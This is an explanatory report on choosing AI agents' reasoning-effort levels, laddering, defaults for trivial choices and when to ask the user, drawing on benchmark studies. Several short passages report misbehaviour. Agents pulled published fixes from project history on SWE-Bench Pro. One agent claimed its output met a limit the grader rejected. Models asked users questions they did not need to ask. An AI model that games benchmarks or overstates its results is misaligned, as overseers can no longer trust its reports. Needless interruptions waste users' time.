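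Some of the additional work was checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest levels, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. Some of this extra checking could guard against mistakes in a real project, but in the study it made no difference to whether those tasks passed.

Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every reasoning level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. It planned less in each call, so it took more steps and had to reread its growing history at each one.

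### Counting the time people wait

The token bill also leaves out the time someone spends waiting. Sun and colleagues add it with the formula

*C*_full = *C*_API + *wN* / (3600*r*)

Here *C*_API is the cost of the tokens, *N* is the number of tokens the model generates, *r* is its speed in tokens per second, and *w* is the value of an hour of the user's time, which they set to $33.54, the average US hourly wage. The same wage accounted for most of the cost of comparing the two CSV libraries.

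For the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol always solved, including the cost of waiting raises the average cost at xhigh from $1.24 to $4.62. The extra $3.38 is for about six minutes of waiting. Across the agent tasks that each model solved at every level, waiting made up roughly 58% to 98% of the total cost.

The formula counts all the time the model spends writing as lost to the user, so it overstates the loss for someone who works on another task in the meantime. If the agent runs overnight, the loss from waiting may be close to zero. The formula also leaves out the time that tools take to run, so it understates the loss for someone who has to wait for a long test.

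### Whether higher effort improves the results

Models usually solve more tasks at higher effort. On AIME, GPT-5.6-luna's accuracy rose from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7% at xhigh. An operator who set every agent to low to save money on choosing file names would lose a lot of accuracy on problems like these.

The benefit is less consistent for agents. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro lets an agent find the published fix in the project's history, and agents did this more often at high effort. Sun and colleagues therefore also tested a corrected version that removes the history. On that version, GPT-5.6-sol solved 59.1% of tasks at both low and xhigh effort, while DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 54.5% at low to 72.7% at max. These percentages are rough because they come from only 44 tasks, but they show why an operator needs to test the particular model.

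Inkling solved 43.2% of the corrected tasks with reasoning off, 25.0% at low and 54.5% at max. An operator who tried only low and max would miss that this model did better with no reasoning than with a little. GPT-5.6-luna's costs suggest the opposite for that model.

Raising the effort can also make a model fail a task it solved at a lower level. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. At its highest level, each of the eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task that it had solved at its lowest.

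Chance could explain most of this apparent harm from extra thinking, because each agent task had only one run per level. Suppose every task had an 80% chance of success at both levels. The chance of passing at the lower level and failing at the higher one would be 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, so about 14 of the 89 tasks would appear to get worse by luck alone. Real tasks vary more in difficulty, and those that a model almost always passes or fails would produce fewer reversals.

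Sun and colleagues also analysed DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks, with four runs at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained seven tasks and lost twelve when effort rose from high to xhigh. But they found that reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance, and they don't claim that higher effort made the model less likely to solve particular tasks.

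The scoring may also have penalised high effort. A SWE-Bench Pro run that passed its tests but cost more than $5 counted as a failure, and Terminal-Bench tasks have time limits. So an agent could fail a task by being slow or expensive even if it was on the way to a correct result. Such failures would matter to an operator with the same limits, but they wouldn't mean that more thinking led to worse solutions.

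On the DeepSWE tasks that a model solved at every effort level, average cost rose with each increase in effort for all five models tested. An operator can therefore be fairly confident that high effort will cost more on easy tasks, but the evidence that it will make the agent fail them is weaker.

### When laddering pays

If some tasks need high effort and others don't, the best policy is to choose a level for each task. Sun and colleagues had models make this choice themselves, giving each one the task description and telling it to pick the lowest effort level it believed would still work. This approach, called self-routing, did not consistently do better than assigning levels at random. The experiment did not test adaptive thinking, because the model had to choose before it started and couldn't adjust later.

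Laddering waits for evidence instead. In their version, the agent tries a task at its lowest level of reasoning and runs it again at the highest level only if an external check fails. To see when this saves money, let *c* be the cost of a low-effort attempt, *C* the cost of a high-effort attempt, and *p* the chance that the low-effort attempt succeeds. Every task costs *c*, and a share 1 − *p* of them also cost *C*. Laddering is therefore cheaper than always using high effort when

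*c* + (1 − *p*)*C* < *C*

which simplifies to *c* < *pC*. With GPT-5.6-sol's costs of $0.27 and $1.24, *p* has to be above about 22%. If low effort succeeds 59% of the time, laddering costs an average of 78 cents per task, a saving of 37%.

That estimate is optimistic because both prices come from tasks that the model always solved. Both policies include a high-effort attempt at the tasks that low effort fails, so those costs cancel out, and *C* should be the high-effort cost of only the tasks that low effort can solve. The high-effort price used here is a reasonable estimate of that. But *c* has to include failed low-effort attempts, which tend to cost more than successful ones. If a failed attempt costs 60 cents instead of 27, the break-even success rate rises from 22% to 38%.

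Sun and colleagues found median cost reductions of 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, compared with always using the highest level. The results on Terminal-Bench were mixed.

| Model on Terminal-Bench | Change in token bill | Change including waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
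| GPT-5.6-terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

The formula helps explain the exceptions. Laddering can raise DeepSeek's bill by 88% only if its average low-effort attempt costs at least 88% as much as an attempt at its highest level. GLM-5.2's lowest level of reasoning is already high, so its first attempt isn't cheap. Before using a ladder, an operator should check that the bottom level is cheap on the tasks in question.

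Laddering matched or improved the success rate of the highest setting in every case, but the study's design guarantees this. Sun and colleagues combined existing runs rather than running a ladder live, and counted a task as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort attempt had passed. That total can't be lower than the number solved by the high-effort attempts.

Allowing a second attempt also helps. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76.8% of tasks with a low-effort attempt followed by an xhigh one, at an average cost of $3.80. With two xhigh attempts it solved 79.9% for $6.04, and with two low-effort attempts it solved 59.6% for $1.69. In this case, laddering from low effort to xhigh gave most of the benefit of two xhigh attempts for much less money, though it was less reliable.

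All these figures assume a check that never makes a mistake, and the study used the benchmarks' own graders. An agent's opinion of its own work is a poor substitute. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol's highest-effort run reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the grader rejected it. The ladder stops too early if a check passes bad work, and the operator pays for an unnecessary second attempt if it rejects good work.

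It is easy to write a good check for the CSV job as a whole, such as a test that exports an order whose address contains a comma and confirms that the address comes back intact. There is no similarly good check for the file name, because a test could confirm that the name is valid and unused, but almost any first choice would pass. If the agent used its own doubts as the check, it would raise the effort whenever two names seemed about equally good, which is when more thought is least useful.

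Laddering also requires the second attempt to start from the beginning, as all of Sun and colleagues' retries did. If a low-effort attempt deletes `legacy_notes` from the live database, raising the effort afterwards won't restore it. An operator who uses a ladder should run the first attempt on a copy, or keep irreversible actions out of it.

### When Claude Code's default was too low

The cost figures support lower defaults, but lowering them carries a risk, as Anthropic found with its coding agent, Claude Code, in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Claude Opus 4.6 arrived in Claude Code in February with high effort as its default. Some users found that it occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and it used up more of their allowance.

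On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Its internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. It restored the high default on April 7, after users said they would rather start with more intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks. Opus 4.7 came later, with a default of xhigh in Claude Code.

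Two unrelated faults make the complaints harder to interpret. From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly erased Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. From April 16 to April 20, a new instruction limited the length of Claude's text, and one later test linked the instruction to a 3% drop in performance. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints had turned out to reflect real problems, and he singled out the erased reasoning.

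Neither fault could have caused the complaints from before March 26, so the lower default probably made some work noticeably worse. Anthropic published no success rates for the two settings, so outsiders can't tell how much worse, or on which tasks. Users' stated preference suggests that they cared most about losses on harder work.

The episode is compatible with Sun and colleagues' results. They measured how much high effort wastes on tasks that low effort can also solve, whereas the users who complained had presumably met tasks that medium effort handled worse. Users also notice a bad result more readily than a few cents saved on a good one. An operator who lowers a default should therefore test the new setting separately on the hardest tasks users bring to the agent, because a small average loss can hide a large loss on a few of them.

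It also shows how much the default matters, since most users kept medium even after Anthropic showed them notices and a selector. The right level can also change with the model. By November 2026, Anthropic had made medium the default again in its developer interface, this time for Opus 5.5.

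## How to choose a default and stop

An effort setting limits how much a model thinks, but it doesn't determine what the model chooses when it stops. For that, an agent needs a stopping rule and a default option. Economists and philosophers worked out most of the theory decades before reasoning models existed, so much of it concerns people or idealised choosers. But one experiment from November 2026 tests language models on choices where neither option is better.

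### Taking the first option that is good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected to theories in which people know all their alternatives and can rank every possible result. He saw no evidence that anyone does this in a choice of any complexity. In his simpler model, a person sets a standard for what is satisfactory, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that meets it. He named this "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in a companion paper in 1956.

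Simon tried the idea on two chess positions, looking for a good move instead of the best one. Two players can make eight moves each in about 10²⁴ legal ways, but he could choose a move in each position after examining fewer than 100 lines of play. Chess moves differ greatly in quality, so he saved this effort by not ranking the good moves against each other.

A simple case shows how to set the standard. Suppose the values of an agent's options are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent has to look at an option to learn its value. Each look costs 0.02. If the best option so far is worth *t*, the next one beats it with probability 1 − *t*, and then by (1 − *t*)/2 on average. Another look is worth taking until the expected gain falls to the cost:

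(1 − *t*)²/2 = 0.02, so *t* = 0.8

The agent should therefore take the first option worth at least 0.8. Radner explains in *Satisficing* that a fixed standard is the best rule for this kind of search, in which the options are independent, their distribution is known and every look takes the same effort.

One option in five meets the standard, so the agent examines five options on average. The accepted option is worth 0.9 on average, and subtracting 0.1 for the search leaves a net value of 0.8. An agent that examined 20 options and took the best would find one worth about 0.95, but subtracting 0.40 for the search would leave 0.55. If the number of options is fixed in advance, the best number is six, which nets 0.74. This is lower because the agent keeps looking after it has found an excellent option, and stops after six even if all of them are poor.

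| Standard | Average number of looks | Average value of the option taken | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (take the first) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

The agent doesn't need to set its standard precisely, because it nets within 0.05 of the best result with any standard between 0.6 and 0.9. But a standard that is much too high is worse than one that is much too low. The agent still nets 0.48 with no standard at all, but it nets nothing with a standard of 0.98.

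In a trivial choice, the acceptable options are much closer in value. Suppose they are all worth between 0.70 and 0.74. Even an agent that found the worst of them would gain only 0.02 on average from another look, which equals the amount deducted for looking. In this model, the agent should take the first acceptable option whenever the range of values is no more than twice that deduction, as with file names, where the range is zero.

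### Whether satisficing is only optimisation with costs counted

The standard of 0.8 came from maximising net value, which suggests that satisficing is optimisation that includes the cost of searching. The economist George Stigler treated search this way in 1961. His example was a person buying a used car, who should keep looking until the expected gain from another look no longer exceeds its cost.

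In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) agreed that the two can be formally equivalent, and noted that he had shown this himself. He objected that the chooser would have to estimate the costs and returns of searching in a situation already too complex to analyse fully. A standard lets the chooser stop without making those estimates.

Simon illustrated the difficulty in 1955 with a house sale. Each day the seller sets a price and accepts the best offer above it. The ideal price equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting, but calculating it takes nearly complete information about the offers likely on every later day. Without that information, a seller can start high, watch the offers that arrive, and adjust. In general, Simon expected people's standards to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

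In *Satisficing*, a review of more than 60 years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) find that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the chooser knows the probabilities, but can be highly effective when the probabilities are unknown. An agent comparing two unfamiliar libraries usually doesn't know the probabilities, since it knows neither how much the libraries might differ nor how long it would take to find out.

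The worked example suggests that a rough standard loses little in such cases. If each look actually deducts 0.04 from the result, twice what the agent assumed, the best standard falls to about 0.72. An agent that keeps using 0.8 nets 0.70 instead of 0.72. This loss is less than half the deduction for a single look, so there is no point in investigating the deduction's true size.

Radner gives a similar result for a manager who looks after several activities, each of which tends to improve with attention and decline without it. The manager always attends to whichever activity is doing worst, a crude rule called "putting out fires". If any rule gives the manager a chance of keeping every activity above a minimum level forever, this one does too. But Radner warns that in some fairly simple search problems, the best policy isn't a standard of any kind.

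An agent that satisfices also needs a plan for when no option meets its standard. Simon observed that a chooser can then either lower the standard or widen the search. The agent should lower the standard if it was only a preference, and widen the search if the task requires it. If the agent wanted a file name under ten characters and can't find a clear one, it should accept a longer name. If neither library handles an address with a comma in it, the agent should look for a third library, because the export has to work.

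Studies of people give satisficing mixed support. Sheena Iyengar and colleagues followed graduating students through their job searches and found that maximisers, who habitually look for the best option, got starting salaries about 20% higher than other students but were less satisfied. In an earlier experiment by Iyengar and Mark Lepper, shoppers were far less likely to buy jam after seeing 24 kinds than after six, an effect called choice overload. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues later combined 50 experiments on choice overload and found an average effect close to zero. Satisfaction and regret are poor guides to how an agent should search. The salary result is the most relevant to agents, because it shows that a long search can lead to a better outcome when the options differ a lot, as jobs do.

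### Picking without a reason

A satisficing agent takes the first acceptable option, which is often no better than the next one. In those cases the agent is picking rather than choosing, in Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's sense, because it has no reason to prefer the option it takes. Ullmann-Margalit quotes Leibniz's view that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things, because "choice must have some reason or principle". An agent that required a reason for every selection could never break a tie.

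A team can impose the principle unintentionally, for example by requiring the agent to justify every decision in the project's instructions. If `orders.csv` and `orders_export.csv` are equally good names, the agent has no true justification for choosing either. It can keep searching for a difference, which wastes tokens, or it can present some minor consideration as decisive, which may mislead the next person who reads the code into thinking the name matters.

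The agent can avoid both by explaining why it picked a name at all, rather than why it picked that one. The programmer needs a file, so the agent has a good reason to pick one of the names, and to do it now, because more comparison would use tokens without improving anything. "Either name works, so I used the first one" is a complete justification, and it should be enough when instructions require reasons.

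Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, saw reasoning models argue for a choice when they should have picked at random. The models played matching pennies, in which two players each choose one of two actions, and one player wants the actions to match while the other wants them to differ. In equilibrium, each player randomises in proportions that give the other the same expected payoff from either action. Foster read a sample of replies from games with unequal prizes. In 48 of them, from three models, the model worked out the equilibrium and then argued for one action instead of randomising. Some of these replies cited the action's larger share in the equilibrium, and others cited the two players' joint earnings. In one, the model noted that it ought to flip a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". The experiment didn't measure how long the models thought, so it doesn't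 show that ties made them stall.

### What a time limit can settle

A tie can delay a decision even when nobody asks for a reason. Lamport proves in *Buridan's Principle* that no device with continuously varying input can guarantee a choice between discrete options within a fixed time.

In the proof, one bale of hay is at position 0 and the other is at position 1. Let *A*ₜ(*x*) be the donkey's position at time *t* if it starts at *x*. A donkey that starts at either bale stays there, so *A*ₜ(0) = 0 and *A*ₜ(1) = 1. If *A*ₜ(*x*) varies continuously with *x*, it must take every value between 0 and 1. So for any time *t*, however late, some starting points leave the donkey between the bales. The argument doesn't depend on how the donkey makes decisions.

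Lamport argues that adding a rule for indecision doesn't remove the problem. If a driver's rule is to stop at a railway crossing whenever it is unclear whether there is time to cross, the driver still has to decide whether it is unclear. Random noise doesn't remove the problem either, because noise that can knock a ball off a knife edge can equally well keep a falling ball on it.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to an agent that reads and writes tokens. Lamport explains that ordinary steps in a digital computer are exempt because their inputs already fall into separate ranges. A program that counts tokens and interrupts the model at 500 never has to resolve a near-tie. But an instruction such as "use the default if you can't decide" can leave the model with a close call like the driver's, because it has to judge whether it is undecided. A limit works better if software enforces it, or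 if it refers to something countable, such as one search of the project.

Like a hard cap on tokens, a time limit can stop the model before it has an answer, so the agent should write down one acceptable option before comparing any others and use it if time runs out. The limit also cuts off difficult choices that deserve more time as well as ties, so the agent has to test whether a choice is trivial before applying the limit.

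Computer engineers handle the arbiter problem by allowing extra time. A computer deciding whether to interrupt its work for a signal can make the decision a few instructions later. The exact timing of the interruption hardly matters as long as the circuit settles, and in a well-designed circuit the chance that it is still undecided falls exponentially with time. Extra time is less useful to an agent comparing file names, because the agent can use it to think of more things to compare.

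Lamport also considers making the decision in advance, for example by always waiting for the train, but no driver will do that when the train is an hour away. Defaults have the same weakness, since "always use the library the project already has" is a bad rule if that library mishandles commas. A default therefore needs a condition that is quick to check. Combining the options can also avoid the choice, as when someone who can't decide between chocolate and vanilla ice cream has half of each, but an agent that installed both libraries would leave the programmer with two to maintain.

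### An order of defaults

When a choice is trivial, an agent can go through the following defaults in order and stop at the first one that gives an answer:

1. What the user has said they prefer.
2. What the project already does.
3. The option that is easiest to reverse.
4. The first acceptable option.

The user's preference and the project's conventions come first because they contain information about what people want, and an agent can look them up quickly. If they don't settle the choice, picking an option that is easy to reverse limits the damage if the choice matters more than it seemed to. Taking the first acceptable option comes last because it uses no information beyond the standard for what is acceptable. This order is based on argument rather than an experiment comparing it with other orders.

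The agent also needs to limit how long it looks for each default. Rereading the request and searching the project once is usually enough. If the agent finds two conflicting conventions, it can follow the file closest to the one it is editing instead of surveying the whole project. If the user asks for hyphens and the project uses underscores, the agent should use hyphens.

In the CSV job, the programmer didn't mention a file name or a library, so the agent starts with the project's conventions.

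| Default | File name | Library |
|---|---|---|
| User's preference | None given | None given |
| Project's convention | If the other exports are `customers.csv` and `products.csv`, use `orders.csv` | Use the library already in the project, if it handles commas |
| Easiest to reverse | All names are about equally easy to change | Use one that comes with the programming language, so there is nothing to install or remove |
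| First acceptable option | The first name that is valid, unused and clear | The first library that passes a test with a comma in an address |

A single directory listing is probably enough to choose the file name. If there are no other exports, the agent takes the first name it thought of. It doesn't have to decide which library is better, because it can call the one it picks from only one place in the code, so that switching later takes one edit.

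If this procedure takes 300 tokens, it costs 4 cents at the earlier price of about $141 per million tokens with somebody waiting, while 3,000 tokens of deliberation cost 42 cents. The order of defaults doesn't cover deleting `legacy_notes`, even if the project usually removes unused columns, because that choice failed the test of triviality.

### How defaults go wrong

A default can introduce an unintended bias, most plainly when a model takes whichever option comes first. Foster tested six reasoning models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one version of his game, the prizes gave the matching player no reason to favour either action. The three models with public weights each took the first-listed action in at least 1,432 of 1,440 replies, and the three commercial models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360. Because Foster had listed each action first equally often,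 each was chosen about half the time, which could have been mistaken for random choice. Listing order had much less influence when the prizes favoured one action.

This is direct evidence about choices where no option seems better, and it suggests that reasoning models already settle for a good-enough option in such cases. That is harmless if the options are equal, but it is a problem if they only look equal and somebody else controls the order. For example, if an agent gets its list of libraries from a search page, the first result may be the one with the best marketing. Software can shuffle the list before the model sees it. An operator can also check for position bias by running the same choice with the order reversed. If the pick changes, the model had no stable preference, and its stated reasons for the pick deserve little trust.

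Software has to do the shuffling because models are poor at randomising. In a separate task, Foster told the models to choose one of two letters with a given probability. At 50%, GPT-6 Luna chose the named letter 84% of the time and Haiku 5.5 chose it 63%. Gemini averaged 51%, but only because it chose the letter 35% of the time when it was listed first and 67% when it was listed second. When the probabilities were unequal, the models nearly always chose the more likely letter, even if it was only supposed to come up two times in three. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, didn't fix this in the models with public weights.

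Showing the models their previous picks made them alternate. At a target of 50%, all 48 of Gemma 4's ten-pick sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas fair coin flips would produce that split in about 12 of the 48. A tool that supplied random numbers worked far better, reducing the models' average error from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what chance alone would produce.

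An agent needs randomness to assign users to the two halves of a trial or select records for a spot check, but rarely to name a file. When it does need randomness, the operator should specify the probabilities and have software make the draw. Offering the tool isn't enough, since Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions in the versions of the game with unequal prizes.

A model also repeats its habits across all its users. In Hou and Tang's logic puzzles, models repeatedly returned the same solution when several were correct. Foster notes that people who delegate decisions to the same model may inherit the same biases, so an opponent who learns to beat one user's agent could beat other users' agents too. He didn't test whether the biases persist in real use. Anthropic describes a milder version of this problem in web design, where models without guidance default to generic patterns, and offers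 a prompt that tells Claude to avoid common fonts such as Arial and Inter.

Sameness helps with most trivial choices, because a programmer can guess where to find `orders.csv`. It does harm when a choice should be distinctive or hard to guess. If the export is at a public web address, for instance, a stranger could guess an obvious file name and download customers' details. The choice then isn't trivial, and the agent should restrict access to the file instead of relying on any name to protect it. Where appearance matters, users can give the agent specific preferences, which take priority over the model's habits.

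The last problem is that an agent may not know what it picked earlier. Suppose it names the file `orders.csv` on Monday and leaves no note. On Tuesday, in a new session, it emails a link to `orders_export.csv`, which fails. Or it finds the name, wonders whether there was a reason for it, and starts the comparison again. Once other work depends on a pick, the options are no longer equal, because changing the name would break something. An agent that doesn't know about the first pick can't take this into account.

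A one-line note can prevent this, such as "Export is named `orders.csv`; arbitrary, safe to change until the email goes out." Recording that the pick was arbitrary matters as much as recording the name, because later readers then know not to look for a hidden reason. For work that spans several sessions, Anthropic recommends plain-text progress notes and git, a tool that records code changes and lets people restore earlier versions. The agent can record its picks in the same notes. It should also store the file name in one place in the code and have everything else read it from there.

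### Telling a model to commit

An operator can put much of this into the agent's instructions. When Claude Opus 4.6 thinks too long, Anthropic suggests telling it to "choose an approach and commit to it" and to revisit a decision only if new information directly contradicts its reasoning. Under the suggested prompt, the model can still change course later if the approach fails.

This prompt is meant to stop a model from reopening a question after it has reached an acceptable option, a behaviour that causes much overdeliberation. But Anthropic publishes no test results for the prompt, so its effect on token use or accuracy is unclear. Anthropic also advises testing any technique written for one model before using it on another, which matters here because the instruction to answer directly failed on Claude Fable 5.2 at most effort levels.

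The prompt also assumes that the model can change course later, which it can't do after deleting `legacy_notes`. An operator could narrow the instruction to choices that are easy to undo and combine it with the order of defaults:

If a choice is easy to undo and the options all meet the requirements, a reasoning model should follow the user's stated preference, then the project's existing pattern. If neither settles it, the model should take the option that is easiest to reverse, or the first one. It should record the choice in one line and reopen it only if a check fails or new information affects it.

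The operator could test this wording on the four versions of the CSV job described earlier, running each version several times with the instruction and several times without it. If the instruction works, the agent should use fewer thinking tokens when the two libraries are equally good. When one library mishandles commas and the addresses contain them, the agent should still pick the other library as often as it does without the instruction. If it picks that library less often, the instruction is making it stop before checking whether the options meet the requirements.

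## When to act and when to ask the user

An agent's first default is to follow the user's preference, but often it can't find one. It then has to decide whether a question like "Does 'the orders' include drafts?" is worth the user's attention. Most evidence on asking concerns requests with missing information. The evidence closest to trivial choices comes from a set of puzzles in which some of the missing information makes no difference.

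### Three kinds of deference

An agent can defer to the user by following a preference the user has already shown, by asking before it acts, or by acting on an assumption and stating it so that the user can change it.

In the CSV job, the agent follows a shown preference if it picks the filename `orders.csv` to match the programmer's other exports. It asks before acting if it asks whether drafts belong in the file and waits for an answer. It states an assumption if it exports only completed orders and writes, "I left out drafts. Removing the status filter will include them."

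Following a preference the user has already shown takes none of their time, though the agent may read too much into a habit. Asking a question takes the user's time even when the agent would have guessed correctly. If the agent instead acts on an assumption and states it, the user spends a few seconds reading it and has to do more only if the assumption was wrong. But this protects the user only if they see the statement while the action can still be undone, so it suits an export better than a deletion.

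*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes Thea, a robot control system. One tool lets the robot ask the user a question and wait for the answer, for example when two objects look alike or it needs permission to touch something personal. Another lets it notify the user without waiting. The system also stores settled answers as standing preferences so that the robot doesn't ask the same question twice.

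An agent that never notices the gap may produce the same output as one that defers. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) therefore sorts research-and-writing agents' replies to vague requests by whether they ask, state an assumption and proceed, or show no sign of noticing. If the agent exports completed orders without comment, the programmer can't tell whether it considered draft orders.

### When a question is worth the interruption

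An agent should ask when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the cost of interrupting the user:

*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the guess is wrong, *L* is the cost of fixing a wrong guess, and *c* is the cost of the interruption. Suppose the programmer needs about three and a half minutes to read the question, remember the context, answer, and get back to other work. At the hourly wage used earlier, *c* is then about $2.

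| Decision | *p* | *L* | Expected loss | Better than guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File name | 0.5 | $1 | $0.50 | No, pick a name |
| Whether to include drafts, if the programmer will check the file | 0.3 | $5 | $1.50 | No, state the assumption |
| Whether to include drafts, if the file goes straight to a customer | 0.3 | $200 | $60 | Yes, ask |
| Deleting `legacy_notes` | 0.01 | $5,000 | $50 | Yes, ask before deleting |

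The agent shouldn't ask about the file name even if it is certain to guess wrong, because renaming the file is less trouble than the interruption. Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask. For the column, asking is worthwhile if the chance of a damaging mistake is above 0.04% (1 in 2,500). An agent that has searched only one application can rarely be that sure.

The two rows about drafts have the same chance of a wrong guess, but *L* is lower in the one where somebody will catch the error early. Stating the assumption also lowers *L* by making a mistake easier to notice, though it doesn't make the guess more likely to be right.

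The rule compares asking with acting on a guess, but sometimes the agent has a third option. Here, it can leave the `legacy_notes` column alone. That gives up at most the $1 of tidiness assumed earlier, so a $2 question isn't worthwhile either. If the programmer had asked the agent to remove unused columns, keeping this one would leave the job unfinished, so the agent should ask.

Asking also helps only if the answer is useful. The programmer may not know that a monthly report reads the column, and would then say yes to "Shall I delete `legacy_notes`?" Asking "Does anything outside this application read `legacy_notes`?" is more likely to prompt a check. If only some answers would prevent the mistake, the left side of the rule should be multiplied by the chance of getting one of them.

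Some interruptions are also more disruptive than others. If the agent runs overnight, a question at midnight can hold up the work until morning. The agent can reduce the delay by first finishing everything that doesn't depend on the answer. When it has to interrupt, it can ask several questions at once, but each extra question still has to be worth the time it takes the user to read and answer.

### Acting when every reading allows the same action

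Sometimes the agent can rule out a question without estimating any costs. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose that an agent should act if some action would be acceptable whatever the missing preferences turn out to be. In symbols, it should act if

*R* = ⋂ Γ(*p*, *f*, *C*) ≠ ∅, over all *p* in Comp(*P*)

*P* is what the agent knows about people's preferences, and Comp(*P*) is the set of complete rankings consistent with it. Each *p* is one of these rankings, not a probability. The objective *f* is the rule for turning preferences into a decision, and *C* is the set of hard requirements. Γ(*p*, *f*, *C*) is the set of actions that would be acceptable if *p* were the true ranking. *R* is the set of actions acceptable under every *p* in Comp(*P*), and the agent can act without asking if *R* contains at least one action.

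The agent should ask the user when each possible ranking allows some action but no single action is acceptable under all of them. When the objective is uncertain, the agent can apply the same test by comparing the actions that are acceptable under each possible objective. If no action meets the hard requirements, learning more about preferences won't help, so the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements. Li and colleagues call this relaxing.

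One puzzle shows how little two requests can differ. Four residents rank four apartments, and the household wants no one to get a very bad result, so it chooses the apartment whose worst ranking is best.

| Resident | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | A | B |
| 2 | D | B | A | C |
| 3 | A | C | B | D |
| 4 | B | D | A | C |

Apartment A wins because it is the only one that nobody ranks last. If the request leaves out only whether Resident 1 prefers C or A, the agent should act, because A is that resident's second or third choice and wins either way. If the request leaves out only whether Resident 1 prefers A or B, the agent has to ask, because one of the two is that resident's last choice and the other wins.

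The other puzzles vary the objective and the requirements. If the household might count either total rankings or first choices, the agent should act, because D wins both ways. If the household might also use the worst-ranking rule, which favours A, the agent has to ask which rule applies. When the agent knows all the rankings and that the worst-ranking rule applies, only C meets a rent limit of 10,000 and a commute limit of 18 minutes. Lowering the rent limit to 7,000 rules out every apartment, so the agent has to propose raising one of the limits.

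In the CSV job, any valid, clear file name is acceptable whatever the programmer prefers, so the agent should pick one. Whether to include drafts is harder to decide, because a file with only completed orders fails one reading of the request and a file with everything may fail the other. But an export of all orders with a status column might satisfy both, since the programmer could filter it, and then the agent wouldn't need to ask.

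If one action is acceptable under every interpretation, the agent can't guess wrong, so the cost rule also favours acting. The two rules can disagree when no such action exists. If the programmer might insist on either hyphens or underscores, Li and colleagues' criterion requires asking, however little the name matters, while the cost rule still favours picking one. An agent can therefore look for a shared action first and apply the cost rule only if there isn't one.

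### Models that ask when they could act

Li and colleagues tested this judgement with 4,320 prompts about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching two groups of people. They paired the prompts like the two apartment puzzles, so that both had the same kind of uncertainty but only one gave a reason to intervene by asking the user or relaxing a constraint. Exact solvers determined the right decisions, so no language model had to judge the answers.

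| Model | Right decisions | Both decisions in a pair right | Wrong when it could act | Wrong when it had to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 76.4% | 21.7% | 3.8% |

Of GPT-6 Astra's 321 errors, 303 came on prompts where it already had enough information to act. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 468 of 551. Half the prompts called for action, so the mix of prompts doesn't explain the imbalance. In one case, the prompt didn't say how a person ranked two options, but a third option was among the best either way. Claude correctly identified the missing ranking and asked for it, but didn't recognize that the answer would make no difference.

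The prompt's wording affected these decisions. Li and colleagues gave three models 2,160 of the tasks again, first with a precise description of what each type of response should contain, then with an added request for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

| Model | Right decisions, original prompt | With the response spelled out | With evidence as well |
|---|---|---|---|
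| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7% | 90.6% | 94.2% |

A stricter score, which also checks the content of the response, rose much more, from 50.8% to 94.4% for GPT-6 Astra, once the prompt spelled out the response. But much of this increase came from fixing unclear instructions. In the main test, GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to relax the requirements on all 720 prompts that called for it, but failed the content check every time because it left out a field that the original wording hadn't clearly specified. The smaller gains in the table are better evidence of improved judgement.

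The request for evidence suggests a quick check for agents. Before sending a question, the agent can write one line on what it would do after each likely answer, and drop the question if every line describes the same action. Reminding models that they could ask or relax made little difference. Giving them four complete responses to choose from helped GPT-6 Astra and Gemini but made Claude worse, nearly doubling its unnecessary interventions.

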